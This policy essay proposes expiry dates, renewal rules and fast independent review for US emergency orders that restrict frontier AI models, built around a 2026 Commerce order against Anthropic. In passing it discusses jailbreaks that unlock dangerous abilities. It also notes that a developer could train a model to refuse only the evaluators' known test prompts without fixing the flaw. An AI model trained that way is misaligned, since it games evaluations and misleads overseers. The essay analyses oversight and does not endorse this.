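In the 1970s a US Senate committee discovered that four old national emergencies were still in force. One of them dated from the bank closures of 1933 (Little, 2025, *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?*). Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, a new emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the President publishes a notice continuing it (text published by the U.S. House of Representatives).

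This has ended very few emergencies. Little counts about 40 active emergencies in January 2025. The oldest is the one President Carter declared in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it on November 3 for another year, because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981. Both statements may be true even if there is no emergency. The renewals serve a practical purpose because American sanctions on Iran began under this declaration and the government wants to keep them. But Congress could put long-term sanctions in an ordinary statute.

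Recent emergencies can become routine too. President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, and federal agencies have relied on it to stop coal plants from retiring. Diamond reports in *One Emergency After Another* (2026) that Trump extended it a year later without further explanation.

Congress was supposed to provide a second check. The Act (text from GovInfo) requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency every six months. In practice Congress treats this as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). By February 2025 members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. The Act originally let both chambers end an emergency without the President's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that impossible. Diamond points out that Congress now effectively needs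 a two-thirds majority to end an emergency, because the President can veto the resolution.

An expiry date can end a restriction by accident. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list that runs to June 2026, records that one emergency concerning Iran "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018 because the White House published its renewal notice late.

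The other warning is that a government can easily replace an expired power with a new one. An emergency declared in 2000 to protect Russian government property expired in 2013, but a 2012 declaration already protected the same property. Presidents also declared six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 to keep export control regulations in force during gaps in the underlying statute. There were sensible reasons for keeping the regulations, but the last of these emergencies is still being renewed, most recently by President Trump in August 2025.

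Under the Act, a President can continue an emergency year after year by repeating the same reason, and nobody else has to agree. Requiring a more senior official to sign renewals would not solve this by itself, because the President is already the most senior official.

### A timetable for AI orders

The proposed timetable asks for more at each stage.

| Stage | Longest duration | Who signs | What the agency publishes |
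|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 21 days | The head of the bureau issuing it | The hazard, the general evidence and the test result that would end the order early |
| First renewal | 30 days | The secretary of the department | New test results, and why a narrower order would not be enough |
| Second renewal | 30 days | The secretary and the head of another department | An updated finding and a plan for an ordinary rule |
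| Extension during rulemaking | 180 days | The same two officials | A proposed rule, open for comment |

Details that would help attackers could go in a classified annex.

A first period of three weeks should be enough for one serious round of testing, since government researchers needed less time than that to test both Anthropic's new classifier and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both developers were large and cooperative, so a smaller company might need the first renewal. A one-week limit would leave officials writing renewals when they should be testing. Customers might also have to change products each time an order lapsed and returned, adding to what Ginsburg et al., writing about temporary law, call "duplicative switching costs". A much longer limit would be hard on small businesses that depend on a restricted model, as Legion did.

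The first order and two renewals add up to 81 days, slightly less than the three months EU law allows for urgent national data protection measures. That should be long enough to draft a proposed rule, since OSHA wrote its vaccine-or-test rule in about two months. The last 180 days match the six months OSHA has to replace an emergency workplace standard. An order could therefore last at most 261 days.

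These lengths suit orders on AI models, because researchers can repeat a test in days. Investigating whether a data centre is passing chips to China takes longer, so a first period of 60 days might be better for orders on data centres.

Someone who did not sign the original order has less to lose by admitting it was wrong. If a cabinet secretary signs the first order, as Lutnick did, someone from outside the department should have to sign both renewals. The Energy and Defense departments are good candidates because they already help review export licences, but they serve the same President, so they will not be fully independent.

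Each renewal should require a new finding, not a copy of the previous one, based on evidence that the agency has gathered or rechecked since the order was last signed. In it, the signing official should state how likely the hazard now seems, what burdens the restriction imposes, whether other available models can do the same thing, and which narrower restrictions the agency considered.

An emergency order can end on a fixed date or when a specified event happens. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) cites a study of Israeli legislation in which about a third of expiry clauses depended on an event. Gangur warns that event-based clauses can leave people unsure whether a law still applies. The extreme example is a law that ends when it is "no longer in the public interest", since nobody knows who decides that. An AI order should therefore name the test the model must pass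 and the body that runs it, and require that body to publish the result. The order would end on the fixed date or when the model passed, whichever came first.

Once an order has expired or reached the cap, no agency should be able to impose the same restriction again, under any emergency power, unless it has evidence that the government did not have when the order ended. A new jailbreak that unlocks more dangerous abilities would count, as would a documented attack. A new official who takes the old evidence more seriously would have to use ordinary rulemaking.

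One model is the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill that would end national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the President could not declare another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of the presidential term. A bill with the same long title was introduced in August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10132 (119th)* (2026).

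Commerce could start writing end dates into its letters without any new law. The cap and the ban on reissuing orders need a statute, because an agency could abandon its own policy. Congress would also have to require public comment on the replacement rule, since export controls are currently exempt.

### An order that ends while the danger is real

This is the most serious objection, and OSHA's COVID-19 protections for healthcare workers are a real example.

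Under the proposed timetable, an agency with good evidence could renew an order in a day. The greater risk is that a justified restriction would lapse because the agency missed the deadline or had no clear test result. To prevent missed deadlines, the agency should have to announce its decision five days before an order expires, which would also give customers time to prepare. If testing is unfinished, the agency should still be able to renew the order the first time, provided it explains what remains to be done. By the second renewal, it should need positive evidence of a hazard, or an argument that the harm would be irreversible and that even a small remaining chance of it is too high.

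A real hazard could still outlast all 261 days. The agency can reduce this risk by starting to draft the permanent rule in the first week, and Congress can extend the restriction. The ARTICLE ONE Act delays the start of its 30-day period if an attack or other emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, and a similarly narrow exception would make sense here. Even so, any firm limit will occasionally end a restriction that should have continued. That risk is harder to justify for a model whose weights anyone could copy than for one that the developer can switch off again.

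### Developers waiting out the clock

Gersen notes that people may not make costly changes to comply with a temporary law if they expect it to lapse. An AI developer could likewise refuse to fix a flaw and wait for day 21.

If renewal depended on the hazard, waiting for the order to expire without repairing the flaw would be a poor strategy for the developer, because an unrepaired flaw is the best evidence for renewal. The developer would also lose sales every day it waited. It might still try to withhold the access that officials need for their tests. If the agency's request was specific and relevant, the agency should be able to treat a refusal as grounds for the first renewal. After that, it should use its legal powers to obtain the information, since a company's refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous its model is.

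Buyers can exploit an end date too. If an order on chips lapsed for two weeks, Chinese companies could buy as many as possible before it returned, and the government could not get those chips back. The five-day announcement would make this worse because buyers would know when to be ready. For physical goods, the agency should therefore finish its review early enough that a justified renewal begins the moment the old order ends.

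An agency could also use a three-week order to extract promises from a company, then let the order expire before anyone examined it. A shorter limit reduces the damage from such an order, but officials would still be tempted to issue one.

### Renewal as a formality

The National Emergencies Act and the seven orders for the Campbell coal plant give good reason to expect that officials will renew whatever they can. Written findings will not prevent this if officials learn which phrases to use, and colleagues in the same administration may sign whatever they receive. The cap is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone's willingness to refuse, but its length matters. PolicyRisk's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* describes a bill that would end national emergencies after five years unless somebody renewed them, and almost any AI model would be obsolete by then.

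Congress could vote on each renewal instead, as the ARTICLE ONE Act would require for national emergencies. The Congressional Budget Office expected that under an earlier version of the bill, Congress would approve most declarations, though there might be fewer or shorter ones (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). A vote may therefore discourage weakly justified declarations even if Congress rarely rejects one. But it would be cumbersome for an order against a single company that may be over in 18 days. It would be more useful at day 81, to continue a restriction that the agency cannot turn into a proposed rule in time.

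Officials may also issue more emergency orders if each one is short. Gersen makes a similar point about legislation, citing anecdotal evidence that temporary laws are harder to block than permanent ones. Agencies should therefore publish how many emergency orders they issue, how many they renew and how often a signatory refuses to sign. If nobody has refused after several years and dozens of requests, the extra signature has probably become a formality.

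## Review and appeal: who should check an emergency order, and how fast

A three-week limit on an AI order guarantees an end date, but nobody has to test the evidence before then. In June 2026 Anthropic learned the government's case in meetings that Commerce had no duty to hold. A better system would let officials act just as quickly but require a review on a fixed schedule. The developer would get written reasons within a day, a technical meeting within three days and a decision within two weeks, and could go to court if the decision went against it.

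### Five steps after the order

The deadlines below run from the moment the order takes effect, except for the court's, which run from the day somebody sues.

| Step and deadline | Who acts | What they see | What the government must show | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons, 24 hours | The bureau that issued the order | Its own evidence | Specific, credible evidence of a serious hazard, and a legal basis | The order lapses after 72 hours |
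| Technical meeting, day 3 | Government testers, the developer and whoever reported the flaw | Prompts, outputs and test conditions | Enough detail for the developer to repeat the test | The evaluators disregard any test the developer could not repeat |
| Outside check, day 10 | Evaluators from another department | All the evidence, including classified parts | That the test results hold up and a narrower order would not be enough | Vetted users regain access if the developer can still switch the model off |
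| Decision to keep, narrow or lift, day 14 | The department's secretary, or another department's if the secretary signed the order | The evaluators' report, with replies from the developer and its customers | That the remaining risk probably justifies the burden | The order ends on day 21 |
| Court ruling, 10 days for temporary relief and 60 for a final judgment | A federal district court | The whole record, with secret parts in private | Legal authority, fair procedure and evidence that reasonably supports the decision | The challenger can ask an appeals court to order a ruling, but the restriction stays until it expires |

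The statement of reasons should disclose who reported the hazard and any commercial interest they have. The R Street Institute asked whether the government can now shut down an American AI lab whenever a vulnerability surfaces, "regardless of who makes the claim". Amazon's commercial interests made its warning fairly credible, because it invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and so stood to lose from a shutdown. A report from a direct competitor would need more scrutiny. The statement should also name an official who will answer written questions about what the order covers, so that a company facing criminal penalties need not guess.

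At the technical meeting, the government's testers should hand over the exact prompts, the model version and the number of attempts. A jailbreak that works on the first try is much more dangerous than one that works for an expert once in 500 tries. Both sides should then write down which facts they agree on and which they dispute. Officials who are negotiating with the company about other promises should not run this meeting, because it may turn into a bargaining session.

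The evaluators should come from outside the department. CAISI would not be independent enough because it reports to the same secretary as BIS. The Energy Department's national laboratories would be a better choice, since they have cleared scientists and their own computers. The evaluators should try to reproduce the finding, compare it with what other available tools can do, and look for variations that go further. They should be free to report that the evidence is inconclusive.

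The standard of proof rises over the two weeks. On the first day, credible evidence is enough. By day 14, the agency should have to show that the remaining risk probably justifies the order's burden. It would not have to show that an attack is likely, but it would need evidence for whatever probability it relied on.

Deciding what should happen when the evaluators are late is hard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for testing it. Under such a rule, models could be released untested whenever CAISI lacked the staff to finish on time. But if the whole restriction stayed in force, the government would benefit from delay. Restoring access for vetted users is a compromise, and it should apply only to models that run on the developer's own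 computers. An order that stops a company from publishing a model's weights should stay fully in force until the decision on day 14, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

### How soon the Constitution requires a hearing

US courts often let the government act first and hold a hearing later, and three cases help show how much later. John Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York. In 1976 one of his horses tested positive for a drug after a race, and state officials suspended him for 15 days without a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave it good reason to suspect him. But state law set no date for the hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days afterward to decide, so Barchi could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court held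 that the hearing had to begin and end "without appreciable delay".

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) allowed much more time. A grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him without a hearing. By law, it had up to 30 days to hold one after he requested it, and another 60 to decide. The justices unanimously accepted the 90 days. They considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the government needed it, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. On the last point, they gave the indictment heavy weight because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause.

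A 90-day wait for review of an AI order like the one in June would be hard to justify under *Mallen*. No independent body had examined the evidence, the order had removed two products from the market worldwide, and researchers can repeat a test of a model in days. *Barry* suggests a simpler rule of thumb, that the review should finish before the restriction ends. The Pentagon's three-month review of Anthropic's exclusion fell far short of that standard, and there was no outside finding comparable to an indictment.

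*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is more useful on what evidence a company should see. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy uses. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, advised against the deal, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still claim a violation of due process. It also held that Ralls was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence behind the decision and to a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence. The court did not question the President's view of the danger. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

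These cases do not guarantee an AI developer a hearing. The courts treated Barchi's licence, Mallen's job and the companies Ralls had bought as protected interests. The Supreme Court has said since the 1930s that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so a developer's claim about its exports could fail. Its claim would be stronger if the order also ended sales at home. Under the *Mathews* test, the result would also depend on the facts of each order. Congress should therefore set the deadlines by statute rather than leave developers to win them case by case.

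### Evidence the developer cannot see

Some of the evidence behind an order may come from spies or intercepted messages. If officials' reported suspicion in June about a Chinese-linked group was based on intelligence, publishing that intelligence could have revealed how they got it.

The simplest answer is an unclassified summary of the evidence. In *Al Haramain v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, partly on classified evidence. A federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness of this, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. But the court upheld the Treasury's decision because it thought this failure had not affected the result.

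A summary can be too vague to answer, like the bare legal conclusion in Lutnick's June letter. In a useful summary, the government would have said whether it believed someone had used the jailbreak, roughly when, and for what kind of task. Anthropic could then have searched its own records for matching activity, which officials could not easily do themselves.

A cleared lawyer can read the secret evidence but usually cannot discuss it with the client. This is a particular problem in an AI case, because the lawyer may not know whether a piece of code is dangerous and cannot ask the client's engineers. Developers should therefore be able to use cleared engineers too. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, and a small developer could not get clearance during a three-week order, so the government would need to clear a pool of lawyers and engineers in advance.

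A court can also appoint an advocate to argue against the government in closed hearings. Since 2015, US law has provided for outside lawyers to do this in significant cases before the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. The United Kingdom has used "special advocates" since 1997 in cases such as deportation on security grounds. The advocate can talk freely with the person affected before reading the secret evidence, but generally needs permission to do so afterwards. In 2009, in a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, Britain's highest court held that the suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. An advocate therefore cannot replace a good summary of the allegations.

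The government may not need secret evidence to defend an order. When TikTok challenged the law that required its Chinese owner to sell it, the Justice Department gave the courts classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not read. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record alone. Judges reviewing an AI order should likewise start with the public evidence and turn to secret evidence only if the public evidence does not settle the case.

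### Customers: standing, money and cases that outlive the order

To sue in federal court, a customer needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the order caused and that a ruling could remedy. A business that has lost a model it relied on can show an injury. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) that the government can cause an injury through the predictable reactions of others. The general shutdown in June was predictable, and Lutnick reportedly wanted it, so the government would have a weak argument if it said that the June order covered only foreign persons and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans.

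A statute could remove the remaining doubt by letting any customer with a contract in force on the day of the order challenge it in court. Customers should also be able to send evidence to the evaluators before day 10. They often know what the developer does not, such as whether a hospital or bank depends on the model and whether a weaker model would do.

Getting money back is much harder. The APA does not allow damages, and the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes rarely helps a customer. During the First World War, the government requisitioned one manufacturer's entire steel plate production for a year. Omnia had a contract to buy some of that steel at a low price and lost the benefit of that contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated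 the contract. An AI customer would be in a similar position, except that in June the government had not even taken the model.

Congress could compensate people harmed by mistaken orders, but it would have to choose which losses to cover. If an agency had to pay for every false alarm from its own budget, it would hesitate to issue orders that were worth the risk when issued. The Department of Agriculture offers a partial model. It pays farmers the value of animals it destroys to stop a disease, without requiring proof of a mistake, but generally does not pay for income lost while their barns are empty. A similar scheme for AI could use a central fund to refund prepaid subscriptions and cover part of the cost of switching to another model. Paying for lost profits would be expensive and would invite inflated claims. Congress could reserve larger awards for orders that had no reasonable basis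 when officials issued them.

Legal fees matter more to a company like Legion. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, a business with fewer than about 500 employees and a net worth of up to $7 million can recover its legal fees if it beats the government and the government's position was not substantially justified. But the Supreme Court held in *Buckhannon* (2001), a case about similar fee laws, that a party has not won just because its opponent voluntarily gave it what it wanted. An agency can therefore avoid paying the fees by withdrawing its order before the court rules. Congress changed this rule for public records lawsuits in 2007 and could do the same for emergency orders.

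The remaining problem is mootness, since withdrawing an emergency order can end the lawsuit over it. Congress cannot tell federal courts to rule on disputes that are over, but it can create a claim for money that survives the withdrawal. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a student sued after college officials stopped him from speaking about his religion on campus. The college then dropped its policy, but the Supreme Court let the case continue because he had asked for nominal damages, a token sum for a past violation of his rights.

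For AI orders, Congress could let a customer who lost access under an unlawful order claim a fixed $1,000. Congress would have to consent explicitly, because the United States cannot otherwise be sued for money. The sum would be too small to deter an agency, but Legion could have used such a claim to get an answer on whether remote use of a model is an export. An assurance about legal fees would have given Legion more reason to continue.

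### What three bills in Congress would do

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could impose its own emergency order that the federal checks would not cover.

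The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. Targeted News Service reports that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July and that Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". PolicyRisk reports that a provisional order could last about 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals.

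The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, which would give the developer an "expedited" hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year. This is a large improvement on the export-control law that applied in June. But the bill should replace "expedited" with a number of days, because an order could otherwise run for most of its 45 days before the hearing. The Supreme Court identified this problem in *Barry*.

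The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyber weapon developed with help that is "not publicly available". Anthropic would have argued that help from Fable 5 was no different from what people could already get from GPT-5.5. Commerce could have pointed to another clause, which excludes risks from information already public "from a source other than a foundation model" and so suggests that a second AI model does not count as a public source. The bill's sponsors should clarify this, because comparisons with other models were central to the dispute in June.

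Under the July version, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop Commerce from avoiding the hearing by sending an "is informed" letter. But an official could still describe the same danger as a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and use export controls. To close this gap, the clause would have to cover any order that takes a model off the market without notice, whatever reason the official gives.

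Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This would add a requirement to consult other departments before an order, which did not exist in June. But if Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, officials could use whichever power had the weaker review.

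Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reports. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Licensing should mean fewer surprises after release, though it would not have prevented a dispute like the one in June, when researchers found the flaw in a model that was already on sale. The regulator could also wrongly keep a safe model off the market by refusing approval or not answering, and an unreleased model has no customers to complain. The bill therefore needs a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal against both refusals and failures to answer.

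The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, along with due process, but does not specify when a developer would get a hearing or who would hold it. These evaluators could supply good evidence within hours, but someone else would have to check any order they had recommended.

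The timing of the SAFE AI Act is a bigger concern. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, Commerce could have the power to stop a model without having safety standards to judge it by. The rights to reasons, a hearing and an appeal should take effect on the same day as the power to issue halting orders. The sponsors are still asking for comments on their draft, so they could add this without much trouble.

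### What scholars, institutes and developers have proposed

Many people who criticised the June order wanted the government to have an emergency power with better rules. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser on national security, called for "meaningful standards and a defined process" in a statute. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) argued that people should be able to know the rules in advance, that officials should act only with clear authority, and that the government should treat like cases alike. Under that last principle, Commerce should also have been writing to other developers with similar models. Frazier works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally sceptical of regulation. He and Rozenshtein often write together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected critics.

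The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, objected to the lack of published criteria and warned that foreign governments would now see American AI as something Washington could cut off at any time. This is a good reason to publish a procedure even if officials think the June order was right, because foreign buyers cannot tell a careful secret decision from an arbitrary one.

Anthropic has the most obvious interest in how these orders are reviewed because it received two emergency restrictions in one year. Days before the June letter, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. After the order, Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Because Amodei's essay came first, this request is harder to dismiss as a complaint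 by a company that had just lost its product. But large developers can afford lawyers, testers and engineers with security clearances, so an elaborate procedure would also favour them over small competitors. The government could reduce that advantage by paying for the outside check and keeping the first hearing simple enough to attend without a law firm.

The Institute for Law & AI said that Congress should not pass an earlier compromise between Obernolte and Trahan as it stood, but that a similar bill with somewhat stronger federal powers and more room for state laws would be an excellent first step. This position is compatible with quick review of emergency orders, and Congress may be more willing to grant a strong power if there is a reliable way to correct its misuse.

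None of Rozenshtein, Frazier, R Street or Anthropic proposed a number of days for a hearing. Their principles would allow a review to take a week or six months.

### The June 12 order on this timetable

Suppose that Congress had already enacted the five steps when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

| Date in June and July 2026 | What happened | What the sequence would have required |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic switched off both models | The same order could have taken effect |
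| June 13 | Sacks described the government's concern on social media | Written reasons, including why approved Mythos users had to lose access |
| June 15 | Officials met Anthropic | A meeting to repeat Amazon's test |
| June 22 | Talks were under way | A report by outside evaluators |
| June 26 | Commerce restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations | A decision to keep, narrow or lift each restriction |
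| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the order | No separate step |
| July 3 | Fable 5 was already back | Expiry, unless Commerce had renewed the order |

The organisations already approved for Mythos would probably have gained the most, because officials would have struggled to explain in writing on June 13 why all of them had to lose access. Those organisations might have kept the model or regained it almost two weeks earlier.

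If the evaluators had confirmed Anthropic's comparisons for Fable 5 and found no variation that was more dangerous, Commerce should have lifted the restriction by June 26, only four days before it did. It might also have done so without requiring the new classifier, which caused false alarms. If they had found a variation that unlocked abilities unique to Mythos, the restriction could have lasted longer than it did, and that would have been right. Either way, the public would have learned whether the danger was real, which it still does not know.

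A court could have ruled by then on whether using a model over the internet is an export. That is mainly a question of law, like the one Judge Moss decided in ten days in *Amica*. If Legion had had a statutory right to sue and a lawyer ready, it might have filed on June 15 instead of June 23 and had a decision on temporary relief by June 25. A factual dispute about what Fable 5 could do would have taken longer, and the judge would have done better to wait for the evaluators.

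This reconstruction assumes that everyone met the deadlines and that Amazon shared its prompts at once. Anthropic's review of the evidence with the government and Amazon took about two weeks, so a complete outside report would have been hard to finish in ten days. A preliminary report on Amazon's own examples seems more realistic, and the search for variations could continue if Commerce renewed the order.

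### Delay, leaks, scarce expertise and the role of judges

None of the steps would delay the order. They would take up the time of officials who might also be dealing with an attack, which is a real drawback in the first few days. But those officials have to know what the danger is to deal with it, and writing a page about it should not take long. A more serious worry is that a deadline could force the evaluators to report before they understand the flaw. They therefore need to be able to say that the evidence is inconclusive, and a model's weights should never be released because a report is late.

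Leaks are a smaller concern with a jailbreak, because the developer has to know the technique to repair it. The government should be more careful with its other tests, because a developer that saw every prompt the evaluators planned to use could train the model to refuse those prompts without fixing the weakness. The evaluators should therefore give the developer the examples behind the order but withhold some variations until the repair is finished. Intelligence about an attacker is more sensitive, and each extra reader adds some risk, so only the cleared evaluators, the advocate and the judge should see it.

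The shortage of experts is harder to solve. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists the duties the July bill would give one new office. The office would license the independent testing organisations, review safety incident reports, update the thresholds that decide which models the Act covers, collect fees and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. Staff with that much to do are unlikely to review an order in ten days, and they should not review orders they advised on.

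The independent testing organisations could help. The July bill would require them to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but Commerce would have 180 days just to write the rules for licensing them. Demand for the same people is also growing because, according to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. An auditor paid by a developer should not judge an order against that developer or its competitors. The government would need to keep a small group of evaluators on call and limit the full outside check to orders that affect many users. This looks manageable for a handful of orders a year, but with a hundred, either the checks would become superficial or the deadlines would slip.

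Judges know less about AI than the company, the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators, and a mistaken ruling could release a dangerous system. Judges can also read much the same evidence in opposite ways, as the two decisions about the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show. Under the proposed sequence, the outside evaluators would already have reported, so a judge would not have to choose between the company's experts and the Commerce Department's. If the department had followed the evaluators' findings, the court should normally accept its view of the danger. If it had overruled them, it would have to explain why, and the judge could examine that explanation closely. Questions about legal authority are different, because judges are better placed than the department to answer them.

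A judge who decides to lift an order should delay the ruling's effect for three days so that the government can appeal. For a model that runs on the developer's computers, three more days under the order would cost the developer a tolerable amount of money. If the order covers a model's weights, the appeals court should be able to extend the delay until it has decided the appeal, because a government victory would come too late if the weights had already been released.
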